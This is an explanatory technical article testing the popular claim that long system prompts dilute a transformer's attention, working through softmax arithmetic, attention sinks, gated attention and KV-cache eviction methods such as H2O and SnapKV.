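# Do Long System Prompts Dilute Attention? The Evidence on How Much of a Prompt a Transformer Uses

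## What the claim says and how attention works

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that usually correspond to a word or part of a word. Developers who build a product on such a model normally place a block of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. It describes the assistant's role, which tools it can call, how it should format answers, and what it must refuse. System prompts range from one sentence to many thousands of tokens, and they tend to grow because developers usually respond to a bad answer by adding a rule.

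Popular advice holds that this growth defeats its own purpose because the model's attention (the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier text) is fixed in total, so each new sentence takes some from all the others. A typical example is tianpan.co's *The Quality Tax of Over-Specified System Prompts*, a 2026 blog post for engineers. It says that adding 2,000 tokens to a system prompt "dilutes the relative attention weight allocated to everything else", and it describes the result for a long prompt as "You wrote twelve paragraphs; the model weighted two of them." A companion post from the same year, tianpan.co's *Prompt Credit Assignment*, describes a typical 2,000-token prompt as mostly inert. Neither post reports a measurement of attention weights, so neither supports the claim.

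The advice bundles together four claims that need separate tests:

1. A small share of the tokens in a prompt receives most of the attention.
2. The remaining tokens are therefore unused.
3. A longer prompt weakens every instruction in it.
4. Emphasis, such as capital letters or the word CRITICAL, restores the attention that an instruction has lost.

Some versions of the claim include numbers, such as only 5% of tokens mattering or quality starting to fall at 3,000 tokens. But the argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in claim 2, an inference from how a model distributes a quantity internally to how the text affects the answer. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the quantity is.

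### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To process a token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token by taking their dot product, which is large when two vectors point in the same direction. The head then divides each dot product by a constant to get a score for the token whose key was used.

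Scores can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into shares, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all n tokens)

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head sum to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds the results. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds them to the current token's vector, which goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

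The budget picture is right that the weights sum to a fixed total, but it tends to be wrong about which tokens attend to which. In models that generate text, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues explain in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), not to every other token, as the post on over-specified prompts claims. Because a system prompt comes first, its keys and values are the same whatever the user types afterwards. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache, which holds keys and values for every earlier token in every layer. At each new step, the model computes a new query and reads from the cache. An instruction at the top of a prompt has the same stored keys and values whether 100 tokens follow it or 5,000. Text added after the instruction can weaken it only when later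 tokens divide their weight among more candidates.

Each head does this separately. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads each. For every new token, that model produces 448 different sets of weights over the same prompt. "The attention a token gets" therefore has no defined value until someone chooses which heads and layers to include, which position to measure from and how to average the weights.

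The choice of which heads to measure, and how to combine them, can change the answer completely. The team trained their model to find the one relevant document among hundreds in its context, then measured the attention weights just before it began to answer. With 500 documents in the context, six heads in layer 19 gave the relevant document a median of 82% of their weight. Six other heads in the same layer gave it 1/500 of theirs, because they act as attention sinks, sending their weight to tokens that carry little content. The average over those twelve heads would be roughly 40%, which describes none of them. Taking the maximum would suggest that the model attends closely to the document, while measuring only the sink heads would suggest that it hardly attends to it at all.

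### The arithmetic of dilution

Take a single head and a simplified prompt. One relevant token has a score that exceeds all the others by d, and the other n − 1 tokens have equal scores. Subtract that common score from everything, which changes no weight. Each ordinary token now contributes e^0 = 1 to the total and the relevant token contributes e^d, so its weight is

w = e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

More tokens mean a larger n in the denominator and nothing new in the numerator. The weight falls, and this fall is dilution. How far it falls depends very heavily on d:

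| Tokens in the context (n) | Weight at d = 5 | Weight at d = 10 | Weight at d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 91.7% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 3.6% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 68.8% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 18.1% | 97.0% |

With a lead of 5, going from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 nearly halves the weight. With a lead of 10, the same change lowers it by seven percentage points, and with a lead of 15, the weight barely changes.

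Rearranging the formula gives the odds of the relevant token, w / (1 − w), as e^d / (n − 1). The weight therefore stays constant as long as d grows as fast as the natural logarithm of n − 1. d must keep rising, but only by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, or 0.7 for each doubling. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves the same for several relevant tokens at once, which is closer to a real instruction. Their lead must grow logarithmically with n to keep a fixed share of the weight on them.

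The advice to shorten system prompts tends to leave out that n in the formula counts every token in the context, including tool descriptions, documents and the conversation so far. Cutting 1,000 tokens from the system prompt of a session that holds 50,000 reduces n by 2%, so no weight in the simplified head can rise by more than about 2% of its former value.

The other is the assumption of equal scores, which is the most artificial part. Suppose the added tokens score 5 points below the ordinary ones. Each then contributes 1/148 as much to the denominator, so 2,000 of them dilute about as much as 13 or 14 ordinary tokens would. But a single added token might score as high as the relevant one, perhaps because it comes from a similar instruction elsewhere in the prompt. At d = 10 and n = 1,000, adding that one token reduces the relevant token's weight from 95.7% to 48.9%, while adding 9,000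 neutral tokens reduces it only to 68.8%. On this arithmetic, the content of the extra text can matter far more than its length.

*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) generalizes this point. It proves that the number of competitors within each distance of the top score determines how much a model must scale up its scores to keep attention concentrated. If the competitors all have equal scores at a fixed distance below the top, the scaling factor must grow in proportion to log n. Other distributions of scores require faster or slower growth.

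### How sharply trained heads separate tokens

Veličković and colleagues prove that dilution is inevitable in an ordinary transformer once the input is long enough. Each attention head's scores stay within fixed bounds, so every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. The researchers also trained a small network with one attention head to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. The head concentrated its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weight spread towards uniformity as they repeatedly doubled the set.

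"Eventually" can mean millions of tokens, however. The same team fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two small open Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and recorded the spread between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average spread was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. Individual heads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the larger. By the formula above, a head with a spread of 5.69 cannot give any single token among 4,000 more than about 7% of its weight. A head with a spread of 14.78 could give one token over 99%, and if that spread held, the proof would not force its top weight below one half until the context passed five million tokens. These percentages are upper limits, because a token's lead over its typical competitor is smaller than its lead over the lowest scorer. One model reading one prompt could contain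 both heads like those in the table's d = 5 column and heads like those in its d = 10 column.

Scores can be well above these numbers. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tests a training method that caps a head's largest score at 30 or 100, and such caps would have no effect if scores stayed near 5. But a high score doesn't guarantee a large lead. In the document-finding model, with 500 documents, the relevant document's best token scored about 25, while the document as a whole led all the others combined by only 1.6.

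The arithmetic explains only part of a real collapse in that model's attention. Gollapudi and colleagues increased the context from 500 documents to 10,000, roughly from 45,000 tokens to a million, and the relevant document's weight in the six useful heads fell from 82% to 0.2%. Making the corpus twenty times larger would by itself divide the odds by twenty, leaving a weight of a little under 20%. The rest of the fall came from the relevant document's score, whose lead over the others shrank as the context grew. On a logarithmic scale, length accounts for 3.00 units of the drop and the shrinking lead for 4.94. The team had trained the model with 256 documents at a time, so the largest test was about forty times the training size. A system prompt of 4,000 tokens, by contrast, is far shorter than the longest contexts used to train current models. The experiment shows that dilution can ruin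 a task at an extreme, but not how much dilution occurs at ordinary prompt lengths.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives the clearest example of dilution with nothing else going wrong, though it is an artificial one. The paper describes a layer with hand-set weights that plays the card game SET, in which players look for matching triples. The layer divides all its attention scores by a number called the temperature, so a lower temperature widens the gaps between scores and makes attention sharper. The best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. Lowering the temperature in step with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs gave correct results at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

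Designers can build the same correction into a language model. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) first let a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate multiplier for the scores at each context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers grew roughly logarithmically with context length. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies every score by s·log n, where each head learns its own s, so the lead d grows with the context. With a raw lead of 5 and s = 0.43, the values in Nakanishi's illustration, the top token's weight stays close to 100% at any realistic length.

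In a test that hid a seven-digit number in a long text, the model with Scalable-Softmax retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because Nakanishi had also changed the setting that encodes token positions, without retraining, and that change hurt the standard model even on short texts. Gollapudi and colleagues found a partial fix in their own setting. At 10,000 documents, Scalable-Softmax raised the relevant document's weight about elevenfold, to only 1.9%, yet the share of correct answers on one benchmark rose from 0.2% to more than 16%.

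Some systems already use corrections of this kind. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, and YaRN, a widely used method for extending a model's context, among those that scale attention scores with length. The paper shows that log n is the natural choice in a simplified model with equal scores, because weaker scaling blends all tokens into one average and stronger scaling leaves each token attending only to itself. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that Meta applies a related adjustment in Llama 4 Scout.

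The right strength for the scaling is still unsettled. When Hayase and Karakida varied it in a Qwen chat model at lengths beyond its training window, scaling by roughly the square of log n, or a little more, worked best. When they repeated Nakanishi's learned-multiplier experiment on another small model, the best fit was closer to the square root of log n.

Dilution follows from the arithmetic of attention, but its size depends on how sharply a trained head separates the relevant tokens from the rest, so it can't be calculated from prompt length alone.

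### Three meanings of "use"

"Using" an instruction can mean at least three different things, so even a perfect table of attention weights would not be enough to tell whether a model uses one.

The first is attention weight, the share of attention that a given head, or a stated average of heads, assigns to the instruction's tokens. Researchers read it directly, which requires access to the model's internals.

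Influence is how much removing, replacing or reweighting the tokens changes the model's internal state or output. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measures it by running a model on two different prompts followed by an identical continuation and comparing the internal vectors along that continuation. Since the continuation is the same, any difference must come from the prompts. Influence can differ from attention weight because a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, and because information travels indirectly, as when one token attends to the instruction in an early layer and later tokens attend to that token. Xiang calls attention weights alone a misleading proxy.

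Adherence is the rate at which outputs obey the instruction. It is what developers care about, and they can test it using only the finished answers. Adherence and influence can differ in either direction. A model that would have replied in English anyway obeys "Answer in English" every time, though deleting the line changes nothing. tianpan.co similarly notes that when removing an instruction has no measurable effect, in some cases the model already does what the instruction asks. Conversely, "Use at most 100 words" might have a large influence, cutting an answer from 400 words to 150, but the answer would still be over the limit.

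The document-finding experiment shows how much such measures can differ in a single setting. With 5,000 documents in the context, the relevant one received 1.8% of the weight in the six useful heads of layer 19 and supplied about 6% of that layer's output. For 33% of queries, at least one head in the layer still ranked it above every other document. The model named the right document for 18.8% of queries. Each figure is a reasonable measure of how much of the relevant text the model uses, but the highest is about eighteen times the lowest.

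The popular advice switches between the three meanings. The claim that a few tokens receive most of the attention is about weights. The claim that the other tokens are unused is about influence, and it follows from the first only if small weights have small effects. The claim that longer prompts weaken instructions is usually about adherence, with dilution as the proposed cause, but added text can also contradict an instruction or give the model more rules to satisfy at once. The case for emphasis requires the most steps, since it assumes that capitals raise a rule's attention weight, that the weight raises the rule's influence, and that the influence makes the model obey. Emphasis could also work without changing the weights, for example if training had taught the model to treat a capitalised rule as one without exceptions. In that case, measuring attention would miss the effect entirely.

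## The first token and the attention it absorbs

In most language models, the first token in the context receives more attention than any other. It is commonly a special marker for the start of the text, so it precedes the system prompt and contains no instruction. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cites a count in which this token had the highest attention weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. So the popular advice is right that a few tokens receive a large share of the attention. Whether this makes the model use the rest of the prompt less well depends on why heads attend so heavily to the first token.

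### A cache that failed without its first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to run models on endless conversations. The KV cache grows with every token, and the simplest way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. They tried this with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a 65,000-token book, keeping 1,024 tokens in the cache. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 5,158 (lower is better). When they instead kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40.

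To test whether the book's opening words mattered, the team replaced them with four line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed something at the start, but almost anything would work.

Models varied a lot in how badly they failed without their first tokens. In another test, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.59 with the first four tokens and 3,360 without them. The figures were 15 and 460 for MPT-7B, but only 12 and 18 for Falcon-7B.

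The collapse happens because softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 100%. Suppose the first token has 80% of a head's weight. If the cache drops that token, the remaining weights must grow from a total of 20% to 100%, so each one becomes five times as large. A head that had been adding very little to the current token's vector now adds a large blend of irrelevant text. In Llama-2-7B, this would happen in every layer after the first two, because the later layers all attend heavily to the first token.

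StreamingLLM, which builds on this finding, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones in the cache. It held perplexity steady over four million tokens, but it doesn't recover tokens the cache has dropped. If a system prompt fell outside the window, the cache would keep only its first few tokens, and the model would continue to write fluent text without the instructions.

### How a head does nothing

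*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that shows fairly clearly why attention sinks form. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Most of the time there is no apostrophe, but the attention weights must still sum to 1. Spreading them over the available tokens would add a mixture of unrelated values to the current token's vector. Instead, the head puts its weight on the first token, whose value vector is the smallest, and so adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues call this an approximate no-op, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

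Training can produce this behavior by giving the first token a key that scores fairly high against almost any query. When a token that matches the query appears, it scores higher, and attention weight shifts to it. The first position works well for this because every later token can attend to it and none can change its key or value.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this explanation by training small models and changing one thing at a time. They counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their weight on average. In their standard model, with about 60 million parameters, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. The team then gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to that key in 73% of heads and left the first token entirely. The model still predicted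 text as well as before, so a sink can evidently function without carrying any content.

They also removed the requirement that a head's attention weights sum to 1, using a sigmoid function to score each token separately. In models with a billion parameters, this cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and slightly raised prediction error. When the team made the sigmoid weights sum to 1 in the smaller model, sinks returned in 30% of heads. This direct test strongly supports the idea that the fixed total creates the sink.

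The content of the text matters much less. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens.

### Other accounts of what sinks are for

The no-op account doesn't explain why a model would need so many idle heads. Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads prevent over-mixing because they don't blend information between tokens. Every layer does some of this blending, and after dozens of layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar for the model to tell them apart.

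To test this, the team changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the vectors of the other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start. If their account is right, sinks should also be stronger in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. Small models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while models trained on longer contexts had many. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their weight was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B.

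These results fit the theory, but the paper goes further and calls sinks "necessary for effective long-context learning", which seems too strong. The sigmoid models did nearly as well without sinks, and so did the gated models described below. A safer claim is that a deep model needs some way to limit mixing, and that softmax models learn to use a sink for this.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations, the numbers in a model's vector for each token, are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a short text were this extreme, and they belonged to the first token and to the first full stop or line break. In the layers after these activations appeared, most attention went to those tokens.

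Setting these four numbers to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, with results close to guessing on several of them. But setting each number to its average over other texts changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. The model depends on them as constants, and they carry no information about the particular prompt.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head barely affected performance. Zeroing the activations probably does more damage because it also changes the token's key, which attracts the attention weight. Models also collapse when the token is deleted from the cache, which removes the key too.

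Massive activations are probably not the whole cause of sinks, though. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 the first token's vector grows sharply at the same layer where the sink appears. But *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced that model's sink to three interacting components, and other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of them. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found that newer models also differ from one another. For each model, they learned an edit to the vectors that should affect whether a sink forms in later layers. The edit weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

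Some sinks can add information instead of acting as no-ops. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and found two kinds of sink that look identical in the attention weights. One kind adds almost nothing. The other has value vectors of ordinary size and adds the same information to every position, which they call broadcasting. It is less clear whether language models do this. A first token could broadcast only a constant, since it can't attend to the prompt that follows, but a sink on a later full stop or line break could in principle carry information about the text before it.

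### A gate that lets a head output nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to output almost nothing, giving them one should make the sinks disappear. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a gate to models with 15 billion parameters. After a head computes its output, the gate multiplies each number in it by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A factor near 0 switches off that part of the output.

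Without the gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in layer 21. With the gate, it received 4.8% on average and 4% in layer 21. The gate was closed most of the time, with an average factor of 0.116.

The team also trained versions with weaker gates. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored in percent.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
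|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.79 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.82 |
| On outputs, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.17 |
| Same factors for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 | 59.02 |
| Factors limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.05 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the no-op account, because a gate whose value can't fall below one half can't turn off a head, and the sink stays almost intact. In the row for value vectors, the largest activation fell by 88% but the first token still received almost 30% of the attention, which shows that a sink can persist without massive activations.

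### SinkProbe

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) examines whether removing the sink also makes a model use its context more evenly. Its test suite, SinkProbe, measures the first token's average attention weight (sink mass), the largest activation, and how often a model retrieves a planted fact from each part of the context. It also reports the recency gap, defined as recall near the end of the context minus recall near the start.

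They tried it on four models of about a million parameters, small enough to train on a laptop. One used ordinary softmax attention, and another added Qiu's gate. The other two were hybrids with three linear layers for every gated softmax layer, and one also changed how later layers draw on earlier ones. A linear layer keeps a fixed-size running summary, so it has no separate weight for each earlier token.

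The gate had no clear effect on sink mass. At the training length of 96 tokens, sink mass was 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it. But three training runs of the ungated model, which differed only in their random starting point, gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so a five-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The gate probably failed because it stayed mostly open. Its average factor was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu's model. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against gating at full scale, as the three researchers acknowledge. The results for the hybrids are even less informative about recall, since both hybrids scored below chance.

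A side experiment gave a clearer result. The team retrained the ordinary model but scored only its final answer instead of its prediction at every position. Sink mass fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, and the three runs now agreed to within half a point. This fits the no-op account well, because a model that doesn't have to predict at positions where nothing is worth reading has much less need for a sink. Recall hardly changed (33.3% against 32.0%), although both models did only slightly better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four values in the context at random.

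The paper's main conclusion is that sink mass and uneven reading moved independently, but the evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. According to the text, the gated model at 768 tokens had the smaller sink and the stronger preference for recent facts. But the paper's figures by quarter of the context show a recency gap of only 0.2 points for the gated model and 15.2 points for the ungated one, which would mean the smaller sink went with more even reading. The models are too small, and the runs vary too much, for either the text or the figures to establish how the two are related. Qiu's larger models offer a better test.

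### Does a large sink waste the prompt?

Rizwan and colleagues describe Qiu's 46.7% as popular advice would: "Almost half of the model's reading capacity was being spent on a marker." Su and colleagues similarly say that attention on uninformative tokens limits what a model can do. If they are right, recovering that attention should greatly improve the model.

Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested them on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks over long texts. At 4,000 tokens, the gated model scored 90.6 and the ungated one 88.9. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. These gains are small, given that gating removed a sink that had received nearly half the attention. The team concludes that sinks may not hurt within the length a model was trained on.

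Even the small gains may have causes other than a weaker sink. In the table above, the gate that could only half close left the sink at 45.1% but still raised the MMLU score by 1.26 points, compared with 2.03 for the full gate. The team attributes part of the benefit to the gate making the attention layer's computation more flexible, which is unrelated to how attention weights are distributed across tokens.

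Sinks seem to do harm when a model has to work far beyond its training length. Qiu and colleagues used YaRN to extend both models to 128,000 tokens without retraining them for it. At that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The extension also lowered scores at 4,000 tokens, by six points for the ungated model and 2.4 for the gated one. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that sinks adapt poorly to the change in how the model encodes positions. The apparent harm therefore has more to do with how developers extended the context than with how long a system prompt is.

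The arithmetic also gives reason to doubt that a sink wastes the prompt. Within a head, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a sink shrinks the weights of rule 3 and rule 40 by the same factor and can't explain why a model follows one and ignores the other. A sink makes the other tokens' weights smaller to begin with, but it also makes them shrink less when text is added. In a head without a sink, doubling the number of equally scored tokens halves each token's weight. If a sink holds 80% of the weight and the number of other, equally scored tokens doubles, the softmax denominator grows by only 20%, and each of the original tokens loses a sixth of its weight.

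Like the average over the document-finding model's heads, the figure of 46.7% combines idle heads with attentive ones, and a head can be idle on one kind of text but attentive on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. Setting this head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code, so measuring attention only on Wikipedia would wrongly suggest that the head is useless.

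The Llama 3.1 figures also suggest that large sinks don't mean wasted prompts. In the 405B model, 78% of heads are strong sinks, the highest share in the family, but the model has 16,128 heads, compared with 1,024 in the 8B model. That leaves about 3,500 heads without a strong sink in the large model and about 550 in the small one.

A low share of attention on the first token doesn't prove that a model makes much use of the others. In Qiu's gated model, tokens other than the first receive 95% of the attention weight, but the gate then multiplies the heads' outputs by 0.116 on average. Many heads presumably still contribute almost nothing because the gate suppresses their outputs, and attention weights don't show this suppression.

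### Which current models have smaller sinks

Su and colleagues group the remedies for sinks into gates, changes to softmax, and learned biases such as the extra key that Gu and colleagues tried. The extra key moves the sink off the first token but doesn't reduce the attention the sink absorbs. Gates do reduce it if the model learns to close them during training. According to Rizwan and colleagues, production models already use gated attention, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and an advertised context of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated softmax attention and 69 are linear.

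Many other recent models still have ordinary sinks. Yang and Song found them in Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, using a strict test that required at least half the heads in a layer to give the first token more than 30% of their weight. Rizwan and colleagues found no published measurements of sinks for the models with the longest advertised contexts. They set success criteria in advance for Kimi K3, including a sink mass below 5% at every length up to a million tokens, but have not yet run the test. It could cover only the model's 24 softmax layers, because the other 69 assign no weights to individual tokens. An instruction's share of attention is therefore undefined in three quarters of the model's layers.

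## Heavy hitters and the figure of five per cent

Popular advice often gives a figure for the share of tokens that matter, usually about 5%. The most likely source is *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a paper about saving memory. When a 30-billion-parameter model handles 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once, its KV cache takes up 180 GB, and the team wanted to know how much of that the model could do without. They reported that attention was "over 95% sparse" and concluded that "only 5% of the KV cache is sufficient" to produce the same token at each step.

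### What "95% sparse" measures

Zhang and colleagues ran OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. For each token the model processed, they counted a head's attention weight as zero if it was below 1% of that head's largest weight. In almost every layer, over 95% of the weights counted as zero.

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so any measure of sparsity needs a threshold. This one can mislead because it is 1% of the row's largest weight, which usually belongs to the first token and has little to do with the text. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its weight to the first token and divides the rest equally among 999 others. Each of those gets about 0.0005, which is below the threshold of 0.005, so the row counts as 99.9% sparse even though half of the attention goes to the tokens that count as zero. Without the first token, the other 999 weights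 would be equal, and the row would count as 0% sparse.

Attention in real heads is less even than this and often concentrated. A more informative measure is the number of tokens needed to cover a given share of the weight. *Kascade* (2025) reports that the top 256 tokens hold 95% of the attention in almost all layers and heads, though that 95% includes the weight on any sink. The number can also vary widely within one head. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a head that puts 96.6% of its weight on two tokens when the task is to find a planted fact. The same head needs about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of its weight when it processes the word "Galápagos".

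### A cache one fifth the size

To decide which tokens to keep, Zhang and colleagues added up the attention weight each token received over many steps. The totals followed a power law. A few tokens, which the team called heavy hitters, had very large totals, and most had small ones. Words that often appear alongside other words in the data tended to have the highest totals, so a token may be a heavy hitter because it is common, even if it doesn't matter to the task.

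H2O limits the cache to a fixed number of tokens and reserves half of the places for the most recent ones. At each step, it stores the new token's key and value and adds each cached token's attention weight from that step to its running total. If the cache is then over its limit, H2O deletes the token with the lowest total, excluding the recent ones. This deletion, called eviction, is permanent, as *MomentKV* (2026) notes for eviction methods in general.

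The table shows accuracy in percent for OPT-30B with 20% of the full cache. The last column gives the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Recent tokens and heavy hitters | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.2 | 25.2 | 43.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 78.5 | 55.8 | 78.5 | 50 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 49.2 | 69.1 | 50 |

Accuracy also fell drastically when the team masked the heavy hitters, and they took this as confirmation that these tokens matter. But the first token is almost certainly a heavy hitter in most heads, and losing a sink can ruin a model whatever text the sink holds. Neither the masking test nor the column for recent tokens can therefore show whether the damage came from losing content or losing a sink. Keeping only the heavy hitters or only the recent tokens also lowered performance, by between 2.85%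 and 22.75%.

We also can't infer from these tests how much of a prompt models need in general, because the full-cache model did nearly as well without most of the prompt. Each prompt contained five solved examples before the question. In another comparison, which left out the examples, the model's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.9% on PIQA, from 71.5% to 70.0% on Winogrande, from 44.8% to 41.4% on OpenBookQA and from 81% to 76% on COPA. H2O with examples scored higher than the full-cache model without them on all four tests, so the fifth it retained was of some use.

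The team tried caches as small as 4%, but they claimed comparable accuracy on most tasks for caches of 10% to 20%, so they also did not show that 5% was enough.

Even a successful eviction doesn't prove that the model didn't use the deleted text, because later tokens may already carry its information in their own keys and values. When developers shorten a prompt, they delete text before the model reads it, so later tokens can't pick up that information.

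### The best five per cent depends on the question

A head that uses 5% of the tokens at each step uses 5% of the prompt overall only if it uses the same tokens every time. In a 2,000-token prompt, such a head uses 100 tokens per step. If five of those 100 change from one step to the next, the head could use nearly 1,100 different tokens over 200 steps, more than half the prompt.

*Kascade* shows the difference with a test in which Llama 3.1 8B could use only the 2.5% of tokens with the highest attention weights, half the popular figure. The model answered questions from the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark as accurately as usual, but the test calculated all the weights first, chose the tokens again at each step, and deleted none of them.

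The selection appears fairly stable within a single text. In *Scissorhands*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that in one sentence, tokens such as those at positions 27, 63 and 98 received high weights from the tokens at positions 178, 228 and 278. To test this more widely, they called a token pivotal for the token at position t if it received more than an equal share, 1/t, of that token's attention. They split texts in half and collected the tokens that were pivotal for any token in the first half. In most layers of their OPT models, this set included over 95% of the first-half tokens that were pivotal for the second half, though the overlap was lower in later layers. The set was considerably smaller than the first half, so the overlap wasn't trivial. An untrained model showed no such pattern.

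*ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that attention heads largely attend to the same tokens, particularly in deeper layers, though some spread their weight over many more tokens than others.

But a selection that is stable within one text can still change with the task. *SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined both the stability and the change. After the model has read the whole prompt, the method adds up the attention weights that the last 16 to 32 tokens give to each earlier token. In each head, it keeps the tokens with the highest sums, and it favors clusters of neighboring tokens so that the model doesn't, for example, retain a phone number's country code and hallucinate the rest.

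This works because the tokens that receive the most attention at the end of a prompt largely continue to receive it during the answer. Li and colleagues found that this overlap stayed high across answers of more than 500 tokens. However, when they gave Mistral-7B different instructions about the same document, different tokens received the most attention, and the overlap between instructions shrank in deeper layers. The best 5% of a document therefore depends on the instruction.

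On most of 16 long-text tasks, SnapKV did nearly as well as the full cache when it kept 1,024 tokens from prompts that averaged about 13,000. On a set of trivia questions, Mistral-7B scored 86.5 with SnapKV and 86.2 with the full cache. But its score for summarizing government reports fell from 32.9 to 25.9 with SnapKV, probably because a summary draws on more of the text. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) found that the share of tokens needed for 95% of normal performance ranged from a tiny fraction for finding a planted fact to nearly 9% for counting words.

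Eviction is much riskier before the question is known. *KVzip* (2025) reports that SnapKV was accurate on Llama 3.1 8B when it compressed the cache separately for each question, but much less accurate when it reused the tokens chosen for the first question.

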